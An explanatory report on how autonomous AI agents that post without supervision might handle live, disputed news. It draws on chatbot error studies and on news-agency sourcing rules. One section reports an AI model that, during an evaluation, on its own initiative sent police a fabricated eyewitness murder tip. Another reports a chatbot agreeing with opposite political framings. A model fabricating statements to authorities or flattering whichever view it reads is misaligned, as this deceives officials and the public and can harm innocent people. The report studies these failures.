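# How autonomous AI agents should post about live, disputed events they were not trained on

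## What makes a live, disputed event hard for an agent that posts alone?

An autonomous AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions on its own, such as searching the web and publishing text. Some agents write about the news, and a few publish before any person has read the text. This unsupervised posting becomes difficult when an event has just happened, the agent's model learned nothing about it in training, and people are still arguing about the facts. It causes little trouble with football results or a company's quarterly figures. Rules for an agent that posts about live, disputed events can draw on news agencies' experience with early and conflicting reports, which goes back well over a century, and on research into how language models handle information newer than their training data.

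Publishers of this kind already exist. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database of about 30 news outlets built around AI from the start. An editor reads every story at some of them, but nobody does at Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site. Two agents, running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather the news each morning, the system chooses and writes the stories, and separate AI programs check them and can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and answers for the result but approves nothing in advance. RuntimeWire, an American site, keeps a person closer to the process. Its founder decided that a disclosure about a hacking incident at OpenAI was news and gave the system the transcript. The site published a first version about six minutes later, three hours before Wired had the story. A system that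 fast can also be the first to publish a story that turns out to be false.

### The harbour explosion

The following example is invented.

- 14:00: A harbour explodes.
- 14:20: One anonymous post blames a missile.
- By 14:40: Three news sites say that it was a missile.
- 15:00: The government says that it was a fuel accident.

An agent that posts without supervision has to decide what, if anything, to publish about this. Its training data ended a year earlier.

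The explosion is a live event because its basic facts are still coming in and may change within hours or days. By 15:00 the claim about the missile is also contested, meaning that credible parties or sources dispute it at the time of posting.

### What the agent has to work with

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how text tends to continue. Given "the ship sailed into the", it might add "harbour". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months, and then refine it for particular uses in post-training. A product such as ChatGPT combines models with other parts, including web access. Developers make an agent by giving a model tools, such as a browser and a memory, and software that lets it plan, act and use the result to choose the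 next step. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". An agent that covers shipping might search for port news every half hour, write a paragraph and post it.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model was released on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June 2026, so it already lacked part of the summer at release. The same page rules out retirement before September 2027, by which time the gap between its training data and current events will exceed a year. The agent in the harbour example is therefore not unusual. Cutoffs also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January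 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model's stated training cutoff is only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff may be up to a few months later. It can also be earlier for a particular subject. *Dated Data* (2024) gives the example of someone who takes tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose information on the tax code stops in 2022. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In *LLMLagBench*'s (2025) comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date its developer gives.

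Systems usually get around the cutoff with retrieval, which means fetching documents, mostly by web search, and giving them to the model to answer from. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes of this kind. Retrieval lets the agent find the anonymous post and the three news reports, which are not in its training text because that text ends a year before the explosion.

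Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about eighty of them. Abstention means declining to assert an answer because the evidence or the model's confidence is too weak. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes a common method, which is to estimate the model's confidence in a reply and withhold the reply if the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is nearly meaningless if the estimate is badly calibrated.

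Abstention covers more than the words "I don't know". Wen and colleagues include expressions of uncertainty, and the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) also count a reply that points out a fault in the question. Suppose someone asks at 15:00 how many people the missile killed. The question may have a false premise, because it assumes there was a missile. Replying "Nobody has confirmed that there was a missile" would therefore count as abstention, while answering "Twelve" would not.

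### Three kinds of dispute

Disputes about an event can be over different things, so an agent that treats them all alike will handle some badly.

At 14:10 the cause of the harbour explosion is an unsettled fact, and perhaps nobody knows it yet. Investigators may find out by evening or in six months. Until then, the agent can post that the cause is unknown, use attribution (saying in the post who asserts a claim), or wait.

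Posts should be firmer about facts that are established but still denied. Suppose instead that investigators recover missile parts from the harbour floor and several laboratories identify them, but the government still blames a fuel accident. The cause is now known, so a post should state that a missile hit the harbour and add that the government denies it. Writing "accounts differ" would be true, but it would leave readers less informed than the evidence allows.

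In a dispute over meaning, the parties agree about what happened. Two governments might both accept that one fired a missile into the other's harbour, but disagree about whether this was lawful self-defence. Searching the wreckage further won't settle that disagreement. An agent can state the strike without hedging, but it should attribute each legal view to whoever holds it.

These categories apply to claims, and a single event can produce claims in all of them. At 15:00 nobody disputes that the harbour exploded, but the cause is unsettled. The question of whether an attack was legal arises only if there was an attack.

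A live, disputed event is hard for an agent that posts alone because an unsettled fact can look the same as an established fact that someone denies. In both cases some web pages contradict others, and the difference lies in the evidence behind them. An agent that mistakes an unsettled fact for a denied one will, an hour after an explosion, accuse a government of lying. If it makes the reverse mistake, any party can get it to treat an established fact as an open question by denying it.

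Research on conflicting search results divides the problem differently. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with their search results, sorted them into five types and proposed a proper response to each:

| What the search results contain | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Answers that agree | Answer plainly |
| Different answers that are compatible | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Summarise the debate neutrally |
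| Some outdated answers | Prefer the recent ones |
| Some false answers | Disregard the false ones |

Other researchers still use the scheme, for example in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026). The scheme has no category for questions that nobody can answer yet. Annotators could mark cases as "Other" but never did, which Cattan and colleagues take as a sign that the five types are comprehensive. But they drew their questions from existing collections, which contain questions such as how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage and are unlikely to include any from the first hour of a disaster.

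Some of the responses go wrong when applied to the harbour. An agent that prefers recent sources would favour the government's explanation, a fuel accident, because it came last, but being later doesn't make a statement more likely to be true. To disregard the false source, the agent would first have to know which one was false. The collection offers little practice in telling false reports from true ones, since only five of its 458 questions involved misinformation.

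### Two opposite errors

An agent can deny something that happened or assert something that did not. If fuel explodes at a harbour, "There has been no explosion at the harbour" is a false denial, and "A missile has hit the harbour" is a false assertion.

An agent can wrongly deny that an event happened because the event is missing from its older training data. In January 2026, for example, some chatbots denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An agent can also make false claims because it accepts new material too easily. Even when its sources are accurate, it may make false claims because language models sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations. For example, it could read an accurate report of an explosion and add a death toll that the report doesn't contain.

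Measures that reduce one kind of error increase the other. If a developer tells the agent to give more weight to search results, it will deny fewer real events but repeat more rumours. A rule to accept whatever three news sites report would make it post the missile report at 14:40. A rule to reject whatever seems unlikely given the training data would stop that post, but it would also stop a true report of a missile attack on a country that had been at peace a year before. Anyone who tests such an agent has to count both errors, because a program that rejects all surprising news would get full marks on a test of false alarms alone.

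"It was a fuel accident, not a missile", posted at 15:05, runs both risks because it asserts one cause and denies the other. "The government says it was a fuel accident" runs neither, because it is true whatever blew up, though an agent that quotes only the government still gives its readers a lopsided picture. Silence also avoids both errors. But people near the harbour may need to know about the fire, and an agent can truthfully report it from 14:00 onwards.

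### What posting adds to answering

Most research on abstention is about answering questions. Wen and colleagues define it as "the refusal to answer a query", and a chatbot that refuses leaves a particular person without an answer. Nobody is waiting for an answer from an agent that posts on its own initiative, so its reason to post has to come from the news itself.

In practice, a timer may prompt an agent to post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Moltbook, a social network where every participant is an AI agent. A scheduler on the owner's machine starts the agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a new post. Moltbook's instructions include the line "communities need participation to thrive". The researchers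 collected 1,312,238 posts in 40 days. Moltbook is unusual, and little of this was news reporting, but the same kind of scheduler could run a news account. It would start the agent at 14:30 even if nobody had learned anything about the harbour since 14:00.

A post also reaches many people at once. A popular chatbot has a large audience too, but it answers people one at a time, so someone who asks about the harbour at 16:00 can get a better answer than someone who asked at 14:40. A news account's followers all get the 14:40 version. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) distinguishes chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on what they produce, from agents, which can cause it directly. Posting has elements of both, because much of the damage from a false missile report would come through readers who acted on it, but no person chose to publish it. Text can also do damage without a large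 audience. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a model under test sent the police a fabricated murder tip, and its developer took two months to report it.

Other people then copy the post. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a case from Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users, and now AI, attach corrections and context to posts. One note wrongly disputed the origin of a protest video on the broadcaster MSNBC, and public accusations of manipulation followed. People had spread screenshots of the note before other users finished rating it. The note was a false denial presented as a fact-check, so denials can spread just as rumours can. A screenshot also stays the same when the author edits or deletes the original. Copies can mislead other agents too. If the agent repeats the missile claim at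 14:40, the next agent to search will find what looks like another report of a missile.

Finally, a post stays up, and people may find it hours or weeks later and read it as current, whereas a chatbot's answer matters mainly to the person who asked, when they asked. Even a careful post goes out of date. "The cause is not yet known" is correct at 14:10 and could be badly misleading the next morning. Somebody or something has to update it, and an agent may have no instruction to do so. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of those who posted on Moltbook never returned to their own threads. If an agent blamed a missile at 14:40 and never returned, its post would still be up at 15:00 with no note that the government had given a different cause.

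## What mistakes have AI systems made about breaking news in public use?

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions publicly on X. When a user tags it beneath a post and asks whether the post is true, its reply appears in the thread without an editor seeing it first. This is close to unsupervised posting, although Grok mostly posts when asked, while a news account picks its own subjects. Most other evidence about AI and breaking news comes from tests in which people question chatbots and grade the answers. These tests measure how often models produce false text about the news, but not how often an agent would choose to publish it.

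### Grok and the Israel-Iran war

In March 2025, X began letting users call on Grok for free. When Israel and Iran went to war three months later, people asked Grok which videos of the fighting were real. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), covers the first days of the conflict, using posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025. Grok published about 450,000 posts in those four days, and DFRLab used GPT-4.1 to help pick out the nearly 130,000 about the conflict. When DFRLab sorted these by topic, nearly half, or some 60,000, fell under misinformation and verification, which included replies about fake videos and unconfirmed claims. A fact-checking desk could not have read nearly that many posts before they were published.

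An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, drew more than 6.8 million views. Its uploader insisted that it was real and tagged Grok, which disagreed. Other users kept tagging Grok, 353 times in all, and it replied 312 times. It sometimes confirmed the damage to one user and denied it to another within the same minute. Some replies attributed the damage to a real missile attack on the airport six weeks earlier, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also said the video contained the text "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text in it is "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

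Later that day, a community note under the video warned that it was fake. Before the note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies had confirmed damage at Tel Aviv airport, or 34% counting those that placed the damage at a different airport. At that rate, a news account that posted just one of these answers would have had about a one in three chance of presenting the fake as real. Differences in how users worded their questions may explain some of the variation, but DFRLab found very different replies to similar questions.

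Accurate news reports contributed to another error. When users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an Iranian strike, it said in several replies that the video was real, based on current reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports described the war but could not show that the video was genuine. An agent could make the same mistake about the harbour. If someone posts a video of a missile in flight at 14:30, true reports of an explosion make the video look plausible but don't confirm anything in it.

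Grok also told one user that an account called Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military, and told another that it was not. The account had a blue tick, which once marked verified accounts but which X now sells. An agent that attributes such an account's claim to "Iran's military" misinforms its readers, even if it quotes the post exactly.

Grok gave steadier replies about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. More than four million people saw a post making this claim, which its author had published earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. Abstaining did little harm, but a better reply would have pointed to the joke.

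DFRLab looked closely at only a handful of viral posts and gives no error rate for the 130,000, so the 31% figure applies to one video and to Grok as it was in June 2025. Similar errors recurred three months later, after the American activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in Utah. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Grok, Perplexity and Google's AI gave false and contradictory information, including denials that the shooting had happened and the names of wrong suspects. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. It does show how one event can prompt both false denials and false assertions, and naming the wrong person as a killer is among the worst things an unsupervised account could do.

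### Fake images and misplaced footage

Since February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models on claims circulating online. Its reporters write a neutral question about each claim, in words an ordinary reader might use, and put it to the models just before publishing their own article on the claim and again afterwards. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors.

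The 39 are entries in a list, and one entry may cover several models. Thirty-three of them date from before Full Fact published its article, and they fall into four groups:

| Error before the fact check | Entries |
|---|---|
| Taking a fake, edited or fictional picture or video for a real one | 16 |
| Assigning footage or a photograph to the wrong place, time or event | 10 |
| Calling real footage AI-generated | 1 |
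| False statements about something other than a picture or video | 6 |

In the largest group, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. A passenger had nearly gone out of a window on that flight, so the picture, like the collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, accompanied a true story. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences. Grok accepted a fake photograph connected with the funeral of Iranian children.

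AI systems have presented old footage as current and dismissed genuine footage as old or AI-generated. Grok presented a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv under Iranian attack. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook footage of a London march in September 2025 for a march by the same movement in May 2026. Full Fact had earlier found that Grok dismissed a genuine police video of a rally by that movement as footage of a 2020 protest. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A rule to distrust all striking footage would prevent many of the errors in the table, but it would also cause more errors like these last two.

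Some wrong answers came with invented evidence. Asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT said it matched footage an Israeli outlet had first posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed to York's city council statements about flags that the council had never published. The same model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and supported this with links to fake news articles. An agent that checked only the main claim in its draft would have missed this error.

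Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. The questions also weren't typical, because fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and look doubtful. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 early entries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven, but these counts are a poor basis for ranking the models unless every model answered every question.

Two of the companies, OpenAI and Google, objected to the method, while X did not reply. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API, which connects software to a model, and so had not tested ChatGPT as consumers use it. It added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves. Google said that its models in the trial were out of date and that the API was unrepresentative of how most people use AI. It also reported that when it entered the same claims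 on the Gemini website, the responses consistently debunked them.

These objections matter for judging the consumer products but matter less for agents, because developers commonly build agents on an API and may choose an older model to save money. An agent that reads social media will also often start from a link, and if it can't open the video, it shouldn't describe what the video shows. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks of the claims were already online, so the result can't show how the website would have answered before then. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also from what Full Fact describes as Google's latest generation.

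### What happens once someone else has checked

Fact checks often led the models to correct their answers. After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window answered correctly, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok stopped describing a fake image of burning ambulances as real and cited Full Fact's article. On X, Grok had begun citing the community note about the airport video within about a minute of the note's first recorded appearance, and it used the note 67 times to tell users that the video was fake.

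But five of the 33 early errors persisted in at least one model. Two Gemini models still called an AI-generated picture of the Earth a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Grok also kept treating the airport video as real in some replies after the note appeared.

The sixth late error was new. Grok at first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, about Britain's "moral compass". After the fact check, it dropped the quotation but stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. That had been true until January 2026, so the model may have relied on older training data while correcting the quotation.

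An agent in the first hour of an event can't count on this kind of correction. At 14:40, nobody has yet published a fact check of the harbour missile, and fact-checkers may later have to correct the agent's own post. The answers Full Fact collected before publication are therefore the better guide to how an agent would do then.

### Wrong details and wrong sources

Full Fact's list is mostly about pictures because most of the rumours it checks involve pictures. Broader tests of news questions find more errors in ordinary details such as dates, figures and names. In *NewsBench*, published in May 2026, the startup Forum AI gave four chatbots 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error, according to the company's *Introducing NewsBench*. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for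 Claude and 43% for Grok.

Many of these errors would be hard for a reader to notice. Claude attributed two remarks about Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had correctly attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Grok turned reports that Iran's forces were degraded into a statement that no effective navy, air force or advanced air defence remained. The reports were right, but Grok overstated them, and a model could just as easily overstate "officials are examining whether a missile was involved".

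Good sources did not prevent errors. Claude had the highest average score for source quality but still got something wrong in four out of ten answers. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Many of these answers would pass a check that only covers whether a draft cites respectable outlets.

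Chatbots' answers to contested political questions could also depend on how the question was worded. Forum AI gave the chatbots two opposite prompts, one saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini discussed both framings without endorsing either. An agent that responded as ChatGPT did while drafting replies to posts in its feed would side with whichever party it had read last.

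Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90% of answers about elections failed, which counts political bias and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors. Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. The company graded the answers with its own AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If that rate also holds for accuracy alone, the judges disagree with the experts in 14% of cases, which is more often than they found an error in ChatGPT's answers. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though grading errors are less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, and the other three developers did not comment.

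Journalists graded the answers in an earlier and more international study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In 14 languages, 22 public media organisations from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common questions about the news, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. The journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, DW reported. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20%.

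Gemini raised the total considerably. According to Tech Brew (2025), 76% of its answers had significant problems, mostly with sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The average for the other three is about 34%. For an agent that states facts in its own voice, the 20% of answers with major inaccuracies is probably the more useful number. Wrong attributions become just as serious when the agent attributes a claim to a source, as in "the port authority says".

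A smaller BBC study in February 2025 had found significant problems in 51% of answers. The later study's result may reflect a slight improvement, but that study covered many more organisations and languages. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested only whether eight AI search tools could identify where news passages came from, and published the results in the Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took passages from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the headline, original publisher, date and web address (Plagiarism Today, *AI Search Fails at Citation*, 2025). The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrongly and rarely admitted to being unsure (Nolan, *AI search engines are confidently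 wrong more than half the time*, 2025). The test did not involve breaking news, and developers have since replaced many of the models. It is still relevant to the harbour agent, which at 14:40 has three reports of a missile and has to find out where each came from.

All of these figures describe answers that a tester read, not public posts. Researchers, including Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, have also run controlled tests of web-searching models on same-day news.

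### Results since the summer of 2026

Newer tests mainly cover elections and public services, where the right answer is on record. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI platforms before the November 2026 midterm elections. By late October, the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). They found that accuracy varied widely between platforms and that answers to English and Spanish questions differed.

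Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by NPR, says that in the October data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The rates for Claude and ChatGPT are close to those Forum AI had measured with other questions and its own judges, so it is less likely that Forum AI's grading created the difference between the two chatbots.

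In a second project, Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation attached to some of the more sensitive subjects. The errors included presenting old figures and policies as current and applying rules for one part of the United Kingdom to all of it, and a few answers changed from one day to the next. These changes happened on settled questions, so confusion about the facts cannot fully explain why models contradict themselves, though the confusion of war might have caused Grok's contradictions about the airport video.

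Recent results are better for claims that others have already exposed. In September 2025 NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated provably false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, up from 18% a year before. In August 2026 NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". AI summaries in search engines still failed on some queries. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had gone wrong, those queries no longer produced a summary, which is also a form of abstention.

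The tests by NewsGuard and NPR differ too much for their results to show a trend. A tester who uses propaganda also has to know beforehand that it is false, and a search engine can often find the same information. Good results on such tests may not carry over to the harbour at 14:40, when the truth about the missile is not yet available to anyone.

### A false statement that nobody requested

The answers described so far were all responses to questions about the event or claim. In another case, an AI model sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia on its own initiative. The tip had nothing to do with breaking news, but it is relevant to agents that post without being asked, and both the developer and the police have confirmed that the model sent it.

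Anthropic disclosed the incident in a report on 9 October 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the report at length. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a tip form, which the model filled in and sent. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named the street given on the page.

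Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a passage in which Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model had produced a typical tip, with a witness and a sighting. An agent that writes news could make the same mistake, because reports of explosions usually include witnesses and casualty figures, and a model has read many of them.

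Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid sending forms. A list of banned actions covers only what its author thought of, and a false witness statement did not clearly fall under any of the bans.

The tip did no known damage. Police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

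## How do news agencies decide that a report can go out?

A news agency sells its reports to newspapers, broadcasters and other clients, many of which republish them immediately. The largest agencies are the Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP). They compete to be first with breaking news, but clients may print or broadcast a false report before the agency can withdraw it. An AI agent that posts on its own has much the same problem, and the agencies have written guidance for their staff on how to handle it.

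The most detailed of these rulebooks is the handbook Reuters issued to its journalists in April 2008. Reuters' newer and much shorter *Standards & Values* keeps most of the handbook's principles, sometimes in softer words. It doesn't cover the 2008 procedures for breaking news, the editing desk or checking rumours, so Reuters may have changed those since.

### Ranking the sources

In 2008 Reuters considered its own journalists and cameras the best source for any event they witnessed. Named sources came next, because readers can judge how close a named person is to the event, and that person is responsible for the statement. Unnamed sources came last, because only the agency is responsible for what they said. Among unnamed sources, Reuters ranked people with real authority over the matter first, then officials such as spokespeople, then what it called designated sources, such as diplomats.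 Authority depended on the subject, so a foreign minister counted as authoritative on foreign policy but not necessarily on finance. By the same reasoning, a harbour master can speak with authority about which ships were in port, but not about who fired a missile.

Reuters now says that its own journalist is "generally" the best source on an event they witnessed, and it prefers a named source "in most circumstances". It has also dropped the sentence that called anonymous sources the weakest. The softer wording makes sense because the old ranking could mislead. For example, a firefighter who has been inside a fuel depot but can't give her name probably knows more about it than a named minister in the capital.

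AFP learned in February 2015 that a source on the record can be wrong. It reported the death of Martin Bouygues, the head of a French industrial group, after the mayor of a village near one of his properties announced it. The company denied the news and AFP withdrew its reports, according to AFP's *Bouygues death denied by French industrialist's group*. The Inquirer's *AFP apologizes to French industrialist after death reported* (2015) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the mayor and the journalist. The mayor spoke openly, but Bouygues' company, which could have settled the matter, had not confirmed the death. According to iMediaEthics' *New Ethics Guidelines for Agence France-Presse*, AFP later wrote new editorial standards because of an erroneous story, very likely this one.

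The word "anonymous" can also mislead. When an agency quotes an unnamed official, the reporter knows who the official is, and the Associated Press (2024) requires that a manager know too. But nobody at the agency knows who wrote an anonymous post on a social network. In separate guidance, the Associated Press bans its journalists from quoting such posts, "no matter how pithy or amusing the tweet". An agency following this guidance would reject the 14:20 post about the harbour before checking whether a second source agreed with it.

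### Using an anonymous source

The Associated Press sets three conditions for anonymous material. It must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the report. The source must be unwilling to give it on any other terms. And the source must be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. Reuters had similar conditions in 2008, but the two agencies differed on when a single source was enough:

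| | AP, 2024 | Reuters, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of sources | More than one | Two or three |
| When one is enough | Rarely: an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that nobody could doubt it | Exceptionally: a policymaker or participant with first-hand knowledge, or an official spokesperson |
| Who approves | A news manager who knows the source's identity | For a single source, the reporter's immediate supervisor |
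| What readers learn | A description of the source and the reason for anonymity | As exact a description as the source will accept |

Before Reuters ran a story based on a single anonymous source, a supervisor had to be satisfied that the source was authoritative, and weighed the past record of both the source and the reporter. A supervisor with doubts could hold the story for more checks. An approved story carried a note of the approval, so that later editors knew a senior journalist had taken responsibility. Supervisors could also give experienced correspondents approval in advance, to keep Reuters competitive on speed. Reuters still requires special authorisation for these stories and limits them to exceptional cases, in which a trusted source has direct knowledge.

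AFP (2018) permits anonymous sources only when it has no alternative or for security reasons, and only if the story is important enough. Journalists who are unsure can ask the chief editor's department, which is open 24 hours a day, "for advice or for a final decision". AFP also tells the public why it granted anonymity, according to its declaration to JTI (2024), a certification scheme for news outlets.

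Reuters has always forbidden its staff to write "sources" when there is only one. Readers take the plural to mean that somebody has confirmed the claim. An agent that writes "reports say" after reading a single article misleads readers in the same way. In 2008, Reuters told its journalists not to base any story on "reports" or "unconfirmed reports".

Reporters must also say what they don't know. In 2008 Reuters called it ridiculous to write that "it was not known" who planted a bomb, because the phrase usually means only that the reporter does not know. "Police said they did not know" is better. At 14:10 a reporter at the harbour would write "The port authority said it did not yet know the cause" rather than "The cause is unknown". Readers then learn who has looked into it, and the sentence stays accurate even if somebody else already knows the cause.

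### What attribution changes

Attribution lets a news agency publish something accurate about a disputed event within minutes. If a ministry says an explosion was an accident, a reporter can confirm that the ministry said this by reading its statement or calling its press office, whereas finding the cause could take investigators months. The report "The ministry says it was an accident" would still be true if a missile had caused the explosion.

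Associated Press journalists have to attribute any disputable fact that AP did not witness, gather or confirm itself, and the attribution belongs in the same sentence. In 2008, Reuters normally put the news before the source, but it put the source first for allegations. In its example, a reporter should write that the Gallic leader Vercingetorix accused Julius Caesar of genocide, rather than write that Caesar had committed genocide and add "Vercingetorix said" at the end. Someone who sees only the start of the sentence in a crowded feed then still learns that it is an accusation.

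Even when a report attributes a claim, a badly chosen verb can suggest that the agency has judged whether the claim is true. Reuters advises its staff to avoid "refute", which means to disprove, and to be wary of "insists", which may suggest that the reporter has taken sides. Readers would take "The government refuted reports of a missile" to mean that there was no missile.

Attribution does not make a claim worth publishing, though. AFP points out that an accurately quoted politician can still be wrong, and tells its staff to ask where an aid worker got a casualty toll. Attribution also gives the publisher little legal protection. Reuters warned in 2008 that an agency that repeats a defamatory remark is as liable as the person who made it, and that adding "alleged" is no defence.

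Reporters can also attribute too much, which makes established facts sound doubtful. The Associated Press wants them to state obvious or well-known information as fact instead of crediting it to anonymous sources. When reporters give background, AFP does not require them to quote views that contradict established facts.

### From alert to update

In 2008 Reuters handled major breaking news in stages:

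| Stage | Length | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Up to 80 characters, or 100 if clarity requires it | At once |
| Newsbreak | Usually no more than two paragraphs | Ideally within 5 minutes of the alert, at most 10 |
| First update | About 200 words | Within 30 minutes of the newsbreak |
| Later updates | Up to 600 words | As the story develops |

An alert is a long headline with a source. One of the handbook's examples is "POMPEY DEAD - SENATE SPOKESMAN". The newsbreak repeats the main facts and the source, adds when and how the news emerged, and explains why it matters. Updates add reactions, background and analysis.

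For the harbour explosion, the first alert might be "EXPLOSION AT HARBOUR - PORT AUTHORITY". It doesn't need to state the cause. A newsbreak a few minutes later could give the time, describe the fire and add that the port authority did not know what had exploded. An early report is much shorter than a later one but needs equally good sourcing. Reuters allowed alerts without a source only in rare cases, such as scheduled economic figures and public ceremonies.

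The alert and the newsbreak stayed on clients' screens, but each new update replaced the previous one. Writers had to carry over the facts from the earlier version, partly so that Reuters could correct any errors in them. Reuters also reminded writers that the latest information is not always the most important. The government's statement about a fuel accident would belong in an update at 15:00, but wouldn't have to become the headline just because it was new.

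Most stories went through an editing desk before they reached clients. An editor called a taster sorted incoming copy by urgency and could check and release a clean alert immediately. Others edited longer stories for structure, accuracy, fairness and legal risk. To save time, some staff outside the desk could send alerts and newsbreaks straight to clients, but a reporter could "under no circumstances" do so without a "second pair of eyes", preferably a senior reporter's. Reuters also applied this rule to its blogs. The rule adds very little delay to alerts, because a colleague can read 80 characters in a few seconds.

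The Associated Press requires its journalists to make sure that "automatically produced content" is thoroughly checked, transparent and clear about its data sources. This requirement applies more directly to an agent, though it does not specify that a person has to check every item.

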